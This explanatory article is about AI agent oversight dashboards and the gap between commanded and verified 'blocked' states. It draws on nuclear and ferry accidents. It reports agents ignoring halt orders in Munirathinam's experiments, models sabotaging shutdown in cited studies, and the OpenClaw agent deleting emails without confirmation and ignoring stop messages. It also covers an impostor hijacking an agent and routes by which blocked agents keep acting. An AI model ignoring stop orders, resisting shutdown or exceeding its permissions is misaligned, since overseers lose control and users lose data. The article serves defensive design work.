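# Oversight dashboards for AI agents that report verified rather than commanded safety states

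## What an oversight dashboard shows

An oversight dashboard for AI agents is a screen from which a person supervises software that acts with some independence. It usually lists the running agents, what each one is doing and which requests await a decision, and it has controls for stopping an agent or taking away its access. When the operator uses one of these controls, the agent's label might change from "active" to "blocked". The new label may mean only that the operator gave the order, or it may mean that a check confirmed the agent can no longer act. The difference matters most when an agent has misbehaved, because the operator then relies on the label to decide whether to keep intervening.

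### From a model's output to an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output can change things outside the conversation. The model only produces text, and a program called the harness reads that text and runs the tools. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) summarizes the process as "the model proposes, the harness mediates, and the environment changes". For example, given a customer's complaint, the model may produce a structured request to send an email, with a recipient, a subject and a body. The email is sent only if the harness reads the request and runs the email tool. The harness then returns the result to the model, which prompts the next step.

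The simplest harness sets the model's instructions, the actions it can take and the rule for when to stop. Harnesses in regular use add features such as memory, handling of passwords and other credentials, spending limits, approval steps, monitoring and automatic retries.

An email therefore passes through three steps. The model proposes it, the harness checks whether policy allows it, and the mail service accepts or rejects it from this account. Zhu and Cai argue for keeping these steps separate. A block (any command meant to prevent or stop an agent's action) works differently at each one. Telling the model not to send email changes only what it is likely to propose. A rule in the harness stops only requests that pass through that harness. A refusal by the mail service applies no matter which program makes the request. Some agents can also operate a web browser with mouse and keyboard,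 so an agent that has lost its email tool might still reach the same mailbox through a web page. Zhu and Cai warn that this second route bypasses the controls unless the same policy covers both routes.

### What is on the screen

AgentGUI, an open-source interface from ETH Zürich, is for researchers and developers who run several agents at once. It draws the agents as workers in a pixel-art office, each at its own desk. Opening a desk shows a timeline, a console, the agent's files and a live activity feed that separates the model's reasoning from its tool requests and their results. When an agent starts helper agents to do part of its work, they appear as small figures beside its desk. The user can type a message to interrupt and redirect an agent.

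*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested its interface on eight people, who answered questions about recorded agent runs. They averaged 90 seconds per question and got 93% right, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an older dashboard. The study was small and measured how well people can read what an agent did. It left experiments with live human steering to future work, so the result does not show whether users can tell that an agent has stopped.

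Microsoft's Agent 365, on general release since May 1, 2026, serves a different person, the administrator responsible for all of a company's agents. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes an overview page that shows the number of registered agents, their users, their hours of running time and signs of risk. Cards direct the administrator to pending requests and to agents that are at risk, have no owner or have errors. A registry behind the overview lets the administrator block, unblock or delete an agent. A linked security product, in preview when Agent 365 was released, can block a single email request when an agent abuses its access to a mail tool.

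The overview draws its figures from several systems that update at different times, and Microsoft tells administrators to expect minor variances. This lag does little harm to a monthly user count but would matter a great deal in a "blocked" label.

Many dashboards also show approval requests, which stop an action before it happens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a plain-language summary of the action, a color showing how easily someone could undo it, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, and a clear notice that the agent will pause if nobody answers. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) reproduces the activity log of an agent that writes group emails. In the log, the model drafts a message, the system files an approval request and waits, the human asks for a different event date, and the model drafts again.

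Stop controls are less uniform. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of them. It found no documented stop option for four others, although they run autonomously. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. The survey relied on public documents and included no tests, so these figures count the controls that companies describe, whether or not they work.

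*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 agent systems and found a similar gap. Many interfaces showed that the agent was working inside a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer, but few showed whether the sandbox was still intact.

### One label, several states

Suppose a customer-service agent is promising refunds it should not, and an operator blocks it from sending email. "Blocked" is a safety state, a condition meant to limit an agent. Others include "paused", "access revoked" and "monitor running". The operator's knowledge of the block can fall into any of five categories.

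| State | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Someone or something has ordered the safety state. | The operator has pressed Block, and the dashboard has recorded the click. |
| Acknowledged | A component has replied that it received or accepted the order. | The harness has returned "rule accepted". A message already in the outgoing queue may still leave. |
| Verified | Evidence gathered where the effect should occur, independently of the order, shows that it did occur. | The mail service has refused a harmless test message sent with the agent's own credentials. |
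| Stale | A check verified the state once, but too long ago to rely on now. | The refusal dates from this morning, and a colleague may have restored the permission since. |
| Unknown | No usable evidence shows whether the order took effect. | The mail service is not responding, so the test gave no answer. |

The first two rows describe the order, and the other three describe the evidence about its effect, so a single block can have a state of each kind. Just after the operator clicks, the block is commanded and its effect is unknown. The effect is still unknown after the harness acknowledges the order. The evidence can also contradict the order. For example, if the mail service accepts the test message, the agent can still send email.

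A green "blocked" label could stand for any row of the table. If the agent can still send email, the label is a false-safe display, meaning it shows a safety state that does not hold.

An agent that an administrator has blocked in Microsoft's controls can still work elsewhere. In its list of administrator actions, Microsoft says that Block prevents any user from using the agent, but according to its detailed instructions, the effect depends on where a developer built the agent. Block affects Microsoft 365 Copilot and other products such as Outlook and Teams if the agent was built in Copilot Studio, but only Copilot Chat if it was built in SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry, a platform for developers. In a separate guide to Foundry, Microsoft adds that the blocked agent "remains fully functional" in Foundry and at its other integration points.

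A Foundry agent that another program triggers every hour could keep sending email after an administrator blocks it. The block would be working as documented, since it controls only whether employees can reach the agent through certain products, but the administrator may have wanted the email to stop. A verified state therefore has to name the action it covers, because a check can confirm or refute "cannot send email from this account" but not "blocked" alone.

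Foundry's Stop command goes further by shutting off an agent's computing resources and making it unavailable on every channel, but it works only on published agents. An administrator can also disable the agent's identity in the company's account system. According to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, the agent then receives no tokens, the digital passes that let a program into other services. Some older agents are listed in the account system as ordinary applications. An administrator can deactivate these too, but Microsoft notes that tokens they already hold remain valid. Such an agent may therefore still be able to access the mailbox for a while after the account system has accepted the order.

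*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from October 2026, proposes that agents send short status reports to a server, which passes them on to dashboards. The protocol records what an agent is doing separately from any restriction on it, so an agent can be "busy" and "quarantined" at once. The "quarantined" status records a decision, and its effect depends on other components, such as the programs that hand out tasks, which should stop giving the agent work.

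The operator may also revoke the credential a quarantined agent uses to report to the server. The server then rejects the agent's reports and, after a set time, marks the agent "unreachable". The agent has lost only its connection to the dashboard and may still have all its others, but an operator could easily read "unreachable" as "stopped". In the table's terms, the effect of the quarantine is unknown.

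An agent's own report does not verify its safety state either. Gosmar and colleagues point out that a compromised agent can keep sending well-formed signals and false reports indefinitely, so their protocol shows an agent's reports beside observations from other components. Zhu and Cai note that even in ordinary work, a task marked "completed" may not match the result the user wanted. They argue for checking the result instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded.

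An agent's work can fall short unnoticed even if the agent is not malicious. In one of the AgentGUI experiments, Zhao and colleagues asked small models to produce 15 files each. One model tended to use a form of file address that the sandbox rejected, which probably explains why some of its files never appeared. When an automated manager inspected the workspace and reported what was missing, the completion rate over 50 runs rose from 44% to 78%.

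### The decision and its effect

Whether the operator gave the right order and whether the order took effect are separate questions, though easily confused. Most of a dashboard's content, such as activity feeds, risk flags and approval summaries, helps with the first question by helping a person judge what an agent is doing. The law also leaves gaps on that question. The EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure for high-risk systems but, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), does not specify who may order a halt or on what evidence.

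Whether an agent has stopped is a separate question from whether the operator was right to block it. An operator can mistakenly block a harmless agent and have good evidence that it stopped, or rightly block a dangerous agent that keeps running. A dashboard that reports verified states addresses whether the agent stopped and leaves humans to judge whether it should have been blocked.

Nuclear and chemical plants are a useful comparison because their operators have long had to rely on lamps and gauges for valves they mostly cannot see. A lamp may show the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's actual position, as one did at Three Mile Island in 1979. Engineers have since learned a lot about sensors, alarms and the people who watch them, and much of it should apply to agents. The comparison is weaker in a few places, partly because an agent, unlike a valve, can write a fluent report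 that it has stopped. Agents are also harder to monitor than a valve that stays in one place and can be fitted with a sensor, since they can run in several copies, hold access to many services and start helper agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limits on the number and lifespan of helpers, partly because some may stay active after the agent that started them has stopped. Even if a dashboard verifies that the mail service now refuses the first agent, a helper with its own credentials may still be able to send mail.

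## Accidents in which the indicator did not show the actual state

Control rooms had misleading indicators long before AI agents did. In the best-documented case, a light in a nuclear power station went out and the operators thought a valve was closed, but it stayed open for more than two hours. Investigators examined what each gauge showed and why the operators read it as they did.

### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

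Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor, which heats water under enough pressure to keep it liquid. The hot water passes its heat to a separate supply, the feedwater, which turns to steam and drives a turbine. If the feedwater stops, the hot water can't pass on its heat, and the pressure in the reactor system rises. A relief valve then opens to reduce the pressure. If it sticks open, operators can close a second valve on the same line, called the block valve.

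Rogovin and Frampton, in *Three Mile Island*, the report of a special inquiry for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reconstructed the accident from computer output, logs and operators' statements. At 4:00 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the reactor was running at nearly full power. Workers had been using compressed air to loosen material in a water purifier. Water apparently got into an air line and closed valves in the feedwater system, though the inquiry could not confirm this. The feedwater pumps stopped, and the turbine stopped about a second later.

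Three seconds after the turbine stopped, the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch (psi) and the relief valve opened, as designed. At eight seconds the pressure reached 2,355 psi and the reactor shut down automatically, after which the pressure fell. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), a notice to other plants a week after the accident, the relief valve should have closed again 12 to 15 seconds after the trouble began. At about 13 seconds, a red light on the control panel went out, but the valve had stuck open.

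The light was on while the control system was sending the valve an electrical signal to open. Nothing connected it to the valve's moving parts, so it showed a commanded state. When the signal ended, the light went off whether the valve had closed, jammed halfway or stayed fully open. A burnt-out bulb would have looked the same. Rogovin and Frampton add that the label beside the light could lead a reader to think it showed the valve's actual position.

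The original control room had no indicator for this valve. The plant added the light and its label because the valve had failed open on March 29, 1978, almost exactly a year before the accident. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a separate inquiry, found that the new light contributed to the operators' confusion. Arguably the light left them worse off than before, because without it they would have had to work out the valve's position from temperatures and pressures.

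The operators closed the block valve at about 6:20 a.m., 2 hours and 20 minutes after the accident began. By then so much water had escaped that the upper part of the reactor core was uncovered and badly overheated. Rogovin and Frampton estimate that a substantial fraction of the fuel would probably have melted or liquefied within another 30 to 40 minutes.

### Why the operators discounted the other readings

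The plant's emergency procedure listed three signs of a relief valve failure. The light appeared to rule out the first, that the valve had not closed. The other two were present: high temperature and pressure in the drain tank, which collects what the valve releases, and a temperature above 200°F in the pipe leading from the valve.

The drain tank had been giving high readings for months. A valve that emptied into it had leaked since the fall of 1978, and operators were pumping the tank out about once a shift. Its gauges were behind the control panel, about a 50-foot walk away, and showed only current values, so an operator could not see whether the level had risen steadily or jumped once. An operator who checked 10 to 15 minutes into the accident found the tank full. Soon afterwards, a disk designed to burst under excess pressure gave way, and a supervisor who checked the gauges saw that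 they showed the tank as empty. He and the operators correctly concluded that the disk had burst, but they assumed that the old leak had nearly filled the tank and that one brief opening of the relief valve had added the rest.

The operators explained the pipe temperature in the same way. The leak had kept the pipe at about 180°F for months, so a somewhat higher reading after the valve opened briefly seemed normal. They also expected an open valve to heat the pipe to well over 300°F. But the valve restricts the flow in a way that limits the temperature to about 300°F, which the emergency procedures did not explain and the operators' training apparently had not covered. The pipe reached 285°F, and the operators twice misread this as 235°F.

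Other instruments indicated a leak in the reactor system. Its pressure kept falling while the pressure in the surrounding building rose. After 38 minutes the building's sump, a pit that collects spilled water, was full. The operators attributed this to the valve's initial opening as well.

One reading suggested the opposite, because the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor system, was rising. The gauge was accurate for that tank, but the operators' training and written procedures treated its level as a measure of all the water in the system, and the plant had no instrument that measured the water over the core directly. With steam forming elsewhere in the system, the pressurizer could be nearly full while the core was losing water.

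About two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically to force more water into the reactor. The operators had learned to avoid filling the pressurizer completely, so they cut the flow. For most of the first hour and a half, the net flow was about 25 gallons a minute instead of about 1,000.

Meanwhile, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The control room had more than 750, with no ranking by importance, and many were hard to read from where the operators normally stood. This was an alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than one operator can handle, often defined as more than ten in ten minutes. A year earlier, an operator had written to his supervisor that the system was "so poorly designed that it contributed little" to analyzing an emergency, and had asked to discuss improvements, but the plant had not significantly changed it. Rogovin and Frampton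 list the alarms among the sources of general confusion but do not trace any one decision to them, so the alarms probably made the diagnosis harder without causing it to fail.

Two valves that should have let emergency feedwater through were closed, and their indicator lights correctly showed this. Nobody noticed for eight minutes, possibly because a maintenance tag was hanging over the lights. Technical analysis suggests that the closed valves did not directly make the accident more severe, but finding them further distracted the operators from the leak.

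The Essex Corporation, a contractor that studied the human side of the accident for the inquiry, attributed several of the errors to "set", psychologists' term for a temporary readiness to notice some things and overlook others. The operators were used to a leaking valve and interpreted new readings in light of it. Someone who had just come on shift found the problem. He saw that the pipe from the relief valve was about 25°F hotter than the pipe from the safety valves, a difference with no obvious harmless explanation, and the crew closed the block valve.

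### How much the light explains

Rogovin and Frampton think a better indicator would probably have prevented the damage. They argue that a switch on the relief valve's stem would have let the operators notice that the valve was open and close the block valve long before the core overheated. But they call the decision to cut the emergency water the more fundamental error. If the pumps had run as designed, the core would have stayed covered even with the relief valve open.

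The NRC's first instructions to similar plants fit that ranking. Its April 1979 bulletin lists six human, design and mechanical failures behind the accident, and the light is not among them. The NRC told plants not to rely on the pressurizer level alone and, once low pressure had started the emergency pumps, to leave them running until certain conditions showed that the core had enough cooling.

An earlier incident also suggests that the light was only part of the problem. On September 24, 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators also cut the emergency water. After about 20 minutes they recognized that the valve was open and closed the block valve. The reactor had been at only 9% power and was not damaged. In February 1978 Bert Dunn, an engineer at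 Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could damage the core, and urged the company to give its customers clearer instructions. It had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened 13 months later. The NRC sent plants a description of the Davis-Besse incident on April 1, 1979, four days after the accident.

Some investigations called "operator error" the fundamental cause. The President's Commission accepted that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but thought this did not explain why they had turned it down. Rogovin and Frampton blamed the whole system of training, procedures, control room design and maintenance. Marsh (2023) lists instrumentation as one of five root causes in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, a short summary for engineers, and says that a "command to close"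 signal is not an adequate proxy for a valve's position.

The light was therefore one cause among several, and probably not the largest, but it may have done more harm than a single wrong reading normally would. The operators' explanations for the full tank, the hot pipe and the flooded sump all assumed that the valve had opened briefly and then closed. The dark light was their main reason for believing that it had closed. A false-safe display can thus weaken good evidence elsewhere, because people will look for an interpretation that fits the display.

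### The rule on direct valve indication

In July 1979 an NRC task force recommended, in the report NUREG-0578, that reactors directly indicate the positions of their relief and safety valves. The NRC set out the details in November 1980, in item II.D.3 of NUREG-0737. The signal in the control room must come from either a reliable device that detects the valve's position or a reliable indication of flow in the pipe beyond it. The signal must show the operator unambiguously whether the valve is open or closed, and an alarm should accompany the display.

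The item allows a plant to use a single measuring channel below the highest safety grade if operators have backup ways to determine the valve's position and the emergency procedures discuss them. It also states that the new displays and controls should not make operator error more likely, a sensible precaution because the 1978 light had misled operators.

The NRC later wrote the requirement into its regulations. Under 10 CFR 50.34(f)(2)(xi), an applicant must provide "direct indication of relief and safety valve position (open or closed)" in the control room. The provision first applied to a group of plants awaiting permits, and the NRC later extended it to new reactor designs.

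Of the two permitted kinds of signal, a position sensor shows where the valve's parts are, while a flow measurement shows whether anything is getting through. If an operator has blocked an agent from sending email, a dashboard could look up the agent's current permissions in the mail service, which is like reading the position sensor, or check whether a message can still leave, which is like measuring the flow. Either is better than a record of the operator's click, although position sensors can themselves fail.

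The rule applies to one type of equipment in one industry. In 1994, before an explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, a control room display showed a shut valve as open. The rule also covers only the source of the signal. It does not require anyone to compare the signal with the order, and a failure to do so was the main problem in the next case.

### Salem: a second order hid the failure of the first

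In an emergency, a reactor's protection system cuts the power to the mechanisms that hold the control rods above the core. The rods then drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction. At Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey, this power ran through two circuit breakers in series, so opening either one would shut down the reactor.

Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage trip attachment and a separate coil called the shunt trip. The automatic signal used only the undervoltage trip attachment. The signal cut power to the attachment's coil, which released a latch, and a lever then lifted the bar that opened the breaker. When an operator shut the reactor down manually, the control activated both devices.

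On February 22, 1983, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20% power when an electrical fault occurred and water levels in the steam generators fell quickly. The protection system correctly issued an automatic shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, the operators responded to the falling levels by shutting the reactor down manually. The manual order succeeded because it also used the shunt trip, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later risk analysis, *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*. The plant's investigation focused on why the operators had needed to intervene and missed the breaker failure, and the plant then restarted the reactor.

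Three days later, with the reactor at 12% power, the protection system issued another valid signal and both breakers failed again. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators shut the reactor down manually.

The first failure took longer to discover. On February 25, the day of the second failure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) warned other plants about the breakers. It also discussed the February 22 shutdown, but stated that the manual and automatic signals had come too close together for anyone to tell which had worked. An NRC team arrived at the plant the next day. According to *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983), the team's questions led the plant's owner to re-examine the computer's printout of the sequence of events. Only then, four days after the first failure, did the owner recognize that the breakers had failed on February 22 as well.

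The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* cites the NRC's finding that control room indications and computer data already showed the failure on February 22, but workers did not realize it. The reactor had shut down, as everyone wanted, so there was no obvious reason to ask which command had caused it.

Breakers of the same type had already failed at Salem's other reactor in August 1982 and again on January 6, 1983. That January, workers cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the trip attachments on Unit 1, supervised by a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse. The work orders classed this work as unrelated to safety, so it received no quality review. The plant had no specific maintenance procedure for the breakers, and nobody had done preventive maintenance on them since they were installed.

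Both breakers worked properly on February 20, but neither did two days later. In the terms used for agents, the verified state had become stale much sooner than anyone had reason to expect. Dircks describes several possible causes that probably combined, including wear, dirt and poor lubrication. Westinghouse had never set a minimum force that the attachment's lever had to deliver, so a weakening attachment could keep passing tests until it was too weak to open the breaker.

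The NRC later estimated the chance of core damage, given both events, at about 4.6 in 1,000. The estimate depends heavily on a standard assumption that operators would fail to shut the reactor down manually one time in ten. The operators at Salem succeeded both times, but the plant's safety depended on someone happening to be watching.

Salem's owners paid a fine of $850,000, the largest the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had imposed up to that time. After the failures, the protection system was changed so that the automatic signal also activates the shunt trip. In July the NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) extended the lessons to every US reactor. Among other things, it required a systematic review of what had happened in each unplanned shutdown before the reactor could restart.

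A similar failure could easily happen with agents. Suppose a rule should automatically block an agent that requests a customer's bank details. The rule fails, but an operator happens to see the request and blocks the agent herself. The dashboard shows "blocked", and a test at the mail service or the database confirms it, but the automatic rule is still broken and may fail again when nobody is watching. To catch this, the dashboard would have to record whether the rule or the operator stopped the agent, as well as whether it stopped.

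### The Herald of Free Enterprise: no report taken as a good report

At Three Mile Island and Salem, equipment failed to carry out a command. On the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, the bow doors worked, but nobody closed them before the ship left Zeebrugge, Belgium, on the evening of March 6, 1987. Water flooded the car deck, and the ship capsized less than half an hour after leaving its berth, killing 193 people.

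The official British inquiry, led by Mr Justice Sheen, found that the assistant bosun, who was supposed to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The officer in charge of loading was supposed to make sure the doors were secure, but officers had come to interpret this as making sure someone was at the controls, ready to close them. That evening the officer thought he saw the assistant bosun approaching and left for the bridge, where he was also due.

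The captain could not see the doors from the bridge and had no indicator for them. Under the company's standing orders, heads of department had to report any problem that would make the ship unready for sea. If the captain had heard of no problems by sailing time, he was to assume the ship was ready. He received no such reports and sailed on that assumption.

A rule like this works only if the person who should report a problem is present and aware of it. A crew member who had closed the doors and one who was asleep would both have reported nothing. Under the standing order, that silence counted as "ready", even though the actual state of the doors was unknown.

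As with Davis-Besse, there had been warnings. The inquiry heard that the company's ships had already gone to sea with bow or stern doors open at least five times. In 1985 one of the company's captains had asked for indicator lights on the bridge, and managers had dismissed the idea, some sarcastically. Within days of the disaster, the company fitted lights to the *Herald*'s sister ships.

In 1988 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, made such indicators compulsory on ferries of this kind. Its rule requires a fail-safe design and a power supply separate from the one that operates the doors. With a shared supply, one electrical fault could stop the doors and also disable the indicator that checks them, which is called a common-cause failure.

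### Different faults, different remedies

These cases went wrong at different points, although they are sometimes all described as failures to show the true state. Each has a counterpart on a dashboard for agents.

| Case | Fault | Counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, relief valve light | The display repeated the order. | "Blocked" appears as soon as the operator clicks. |
| Three Mile Island, drain tank and pipe | Operators attributed real evidence to a familiar nuisance. | Messages from a blocked agent look like the delayed messages that operators see every day. |
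| Three Mile Island, feedwater valves | The display was correct, but nobody noticed it. | A "still active" warning is on a page that nobody has open. |
| Salem | A second order produced the expected result and hid the failure of the first. | A manual block hides a broken automatic rule. |
| *Herald of Free Enterprise* | People took the lack of a bad report as confirmation. | "Monitor running" stays green because the monitor has reported no error, although it has crashed. |

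A remedy for one of these faults may not fix another. A position sensor would have corrected the light at Three Mile Island. Salem already had data showing that the breakers had failed, but did not routinely compare those data with the order. On the *Herald*, either an indicator or a rule that the captain must wait for a positive report would probably have kept the ship in port.

The *Herald*'s fault may be the easiest to build into software by accident. A crashed program sends no error messages, so a dashboard that turns red only when an error arrives will keep showing green. To avoid this, the dashboard would need regular evidence that the monitor is working and would have to show "unknown" when that evidence stops.

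## The path from a block command to a stopped agent

A command to block an AI agent takes a more complicated path than a command to close a valve, which usually travels along one cable to one motor. The block command passes through a chain of programs, often belonging to different companies, and any of them can accept it while the agent keeps running.

Suppose the operator blocks the customer-service agent that is promising refunds it should not. A script the agent started is sending 200 refund emails, one every ten seconds. A helper agent is answering a second batch of complaints, and a nightly job will write to customers who have not replied. The operator wants all of it to stop.

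The click goes to a control service, the program behind the dashboard, which stores the order as a rule. The harness should then apply the rule, as should the tool gateway, a program that checks each request before it reaches a tool. The path continues to the agent's credentials, the running script, the helper, the nightly job and the mail service.

### Where someone can halt an agent

*The Law of Stop* lists six places where someone can halt a running agent and, for each, a way around the halt or a limit on it.

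| Site | What a halt achieves | What it leaves open | Who usually controls the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model produces no new output. | The harness may still carry out earlier instructions. | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | The agent loses a tool. | The agent's program may retry, use another tool or find another route. | The company using the agent |
| The server running the agent's program | The program shuts down. | Someone can start it again elsewhere. | The company using the agent, or its cloud operator |
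| The servers running the model | The model stops answering requests. | The agent's program keeps running, with tool requests already issued. | Model provider |
| The computing hardware | The model has no processors to run on. | Today's export controls cover who acquires chips, not how they run. | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | The equipment shuts down. | Effects elsewhere remain, and the logs may be damaged. | Utility or data center |

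The operator in the example controls the connections to tools and perhaps the agent's server. The provider would have to halt the model itself, which could affect many other customers. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

None of the six halts reverses what the agent has already done outside its own environment. *The Law of Stop* states, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." In the example, some emails may be waiting in the mail service's queue and others may have reached customers. Someone who finds the queue in time can still cancel the waiting emails, but once a customer has read a promise, it needs a correction.

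A complete stop may therefore require halts at several sites, in a sensible order, with a check at each one. No law or standard that *The Law of Stop* surveyed provides for this.

### From the click to a stored rule

The dashboard receives the operator's click and sends a request to the control service. Some dashboards might show "blocked" before the service replies. If the connection drops or the operator's login has expired, the request never arrives. No later component will report a problem, because none has received anything.

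The control service should first check who sent the order, because a loose check can let an impostor control the agent. *The Law of Stop* describes an agent that accepted instructions by chat. A stranger changed his display name to match the owner's, and the agent then followed his instructions to shut down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights.

If the order is genuine, the control service stores it as a rule and sends the rule to the enforcement points, the components that can prevent an action. The reply "accepted" may mean only that the service has stored the rule. An enforcement point that is offline will miss the update. One that fetches new rules every five minutes could let the script send another 30 emails before its next fetch.

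A stored rule can also have no effect. Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many computers, lets an administrator write a network policy that sets which programs may connect to each other. Such a policy could block the agent from the mail server. Kubernetes checks the policy's format, stores it and confirms that it exists, but leaves enforcement to a separate network plugin. Not every plugin supports network policies, and according to the official Kubernetes documentation, a policy does nothing without a component that implements it. The administrator can still read back the policy, which may be written correctly, even when nothing enforces it.

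Even a working check may let some requests through by design. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) presents a check for Kubernetes that can refuse changes an agent requests, and confirms on a live system that it does so. If the check fails to respond, Kubernetes allows the change, because otherwise one faulty check could freeze the whole system. The check also covers only changes and certain connections, so a blocked agent can still read data.

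### Asking the model to stop

When the halt reaches the harness, the harness can enforce it by ending the agent's loop and starting no more tools, or it can pass the halt to the model as a message and rely on the model to comply. Munirathinam measured how well each approach works.

In the main experiment on compliance, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, had to log in to a server, check its disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, and write a summary. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice that the operation had been halted, with instructions for any AI agent to issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator. The notice arrived as a message in the conversation in 20 trials, and at the end of the output from the agent's own command in another 20. A server could add the notice to that output without any access to the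 harness.

None of the 40 agents stopped. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, which was essentially the rest of the job. The placement of the notice affected only whether the agents mentioned it. All 20 agents that received it in the conversation acknowledged the halt in their final message, and none of the 20 that received it in tool output did. The agents that acknowledged it tended to finish the checks, write the summary and then add that someone had asked them to stop, sometimes with an apology.

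When Munirathinam repeated the tool-output version with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model stopped in 16 of 20 trials, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. Low rates also appeared among newer models. On a simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in all 20 trials, but each of the other five, including the more recent Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in at most 5 of 20. Across all six models, the agents stopped in 28 of 120 trials.

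Munirathinam then had the harness scan every tool result for the halt notice and end the loop as soon as one appeared. This stopped the agent in all 120 trials, and the harness never halted by mistake in 60 trials without a notice. An agent cannot continue once its loop has ended, so a perfect score is unsurprising, and Munirathinam describes it as an engineering check. The agents started no further actions, but because the tools were simulated, the trials do not show what happens to a real command that is already running.

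There are reasons to interpret the compliance rates cautiously. The main task was harmless, so finishing it did little harm. Hiding instructions in tool output is also a standard way to attack an agent, so a well-trained model arguably should ignore them. The result is harder to excuse when the notice appeared in the conversation, although that notice did not prove who had sent it.

Rates of resistance to shutdown also vary widely across studies. *The Law of Stop* cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. In a benchmark of more ordinary situations, the resistance rate was about 16%. At either rate, a message to the model is too unreliable to count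 as a block.

A harness that does enforce stop orders still has to check for them often enough. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out 30 design decisions drawn mainly from building a desktop harness called Crewroom. If a harness checks for a stop order only once per step, one more tool can start before the order is detected. Checking before every tool and every request to the model prevents this. The harness should also withdraw any open approval requests, or someone who clicks "Allow" a minute later may trigger the action the operator has just blocked.

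### The OpenClaw inbox incident

A widely reported case from February 2026 shows what can happen when chat is the only way to stop an agent. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her email. It ran on a Mac mini, and she gave it instructions by chat from her phone. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the same workflow had run well on a test inbox for weeks.

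Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but it started removing emails from her real inbox without asking. A screenshot of the chat in her post, which Willison (2026) reproduced, shows a command labeled "Nuclear option" with a note about trashing everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. Yue asked from her phone what was going on and told the agent to stop, but it continued. She ran to the computer and shut the agent down there. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that nothing had worked until she ended every process on the computer. The agent apologized and promised that it would not happen again.

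Accounts disagree on how many emails the agent deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete" emails. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, whose summary is AI-generated, puts the number in the hundreds. ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails* describes the inbox as "indiscriminately cleared", which is hard to reconcile with a command that spared recent messages and a keep list. Yue's words suggest that the agent had begun deleting emails before she stopped it, but they do not establish how many it deleted.

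It is also unclear why the messages from her phone failed. If a message arrives while the agent is working, some harnesses hold it until the current job ends. The model may therefore not have received her orders in time, or it may have received them and carried on, as GPT-4o did in Munirathinam's experiment. Either way, the control that worked was on the Mac mini, and she could not reach it from her phone.

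The instruction to ask first had failed earlier, for a different reason. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a conversation grows too long, the harness compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. This step is called compaction. According to the AI Incident Database, Yue said the agent lost her instruction this way. The instruction had existed only in the conversation. Joshi proposes that the harness keep standing rules in a separate file and add them again after each summary. An approval step enforced by the harness would be safer still, because the agent could not have deleted anything without approval, even if the summary left out the rule.

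### Gateways, tokens and open connections

The next enforcement point is the tool gateway, which checks each tool request from the harness against the current rules and either passes it on or refuses it. With an up-to-date rule, the gateway can reliably refuse new requests to the email tool, but it can't stop a request it has already passed on or a script that contacts the mail server directly. The refund script in the example might need only one approval, when it starts, and then send all 200 emails without going through the gateway again.

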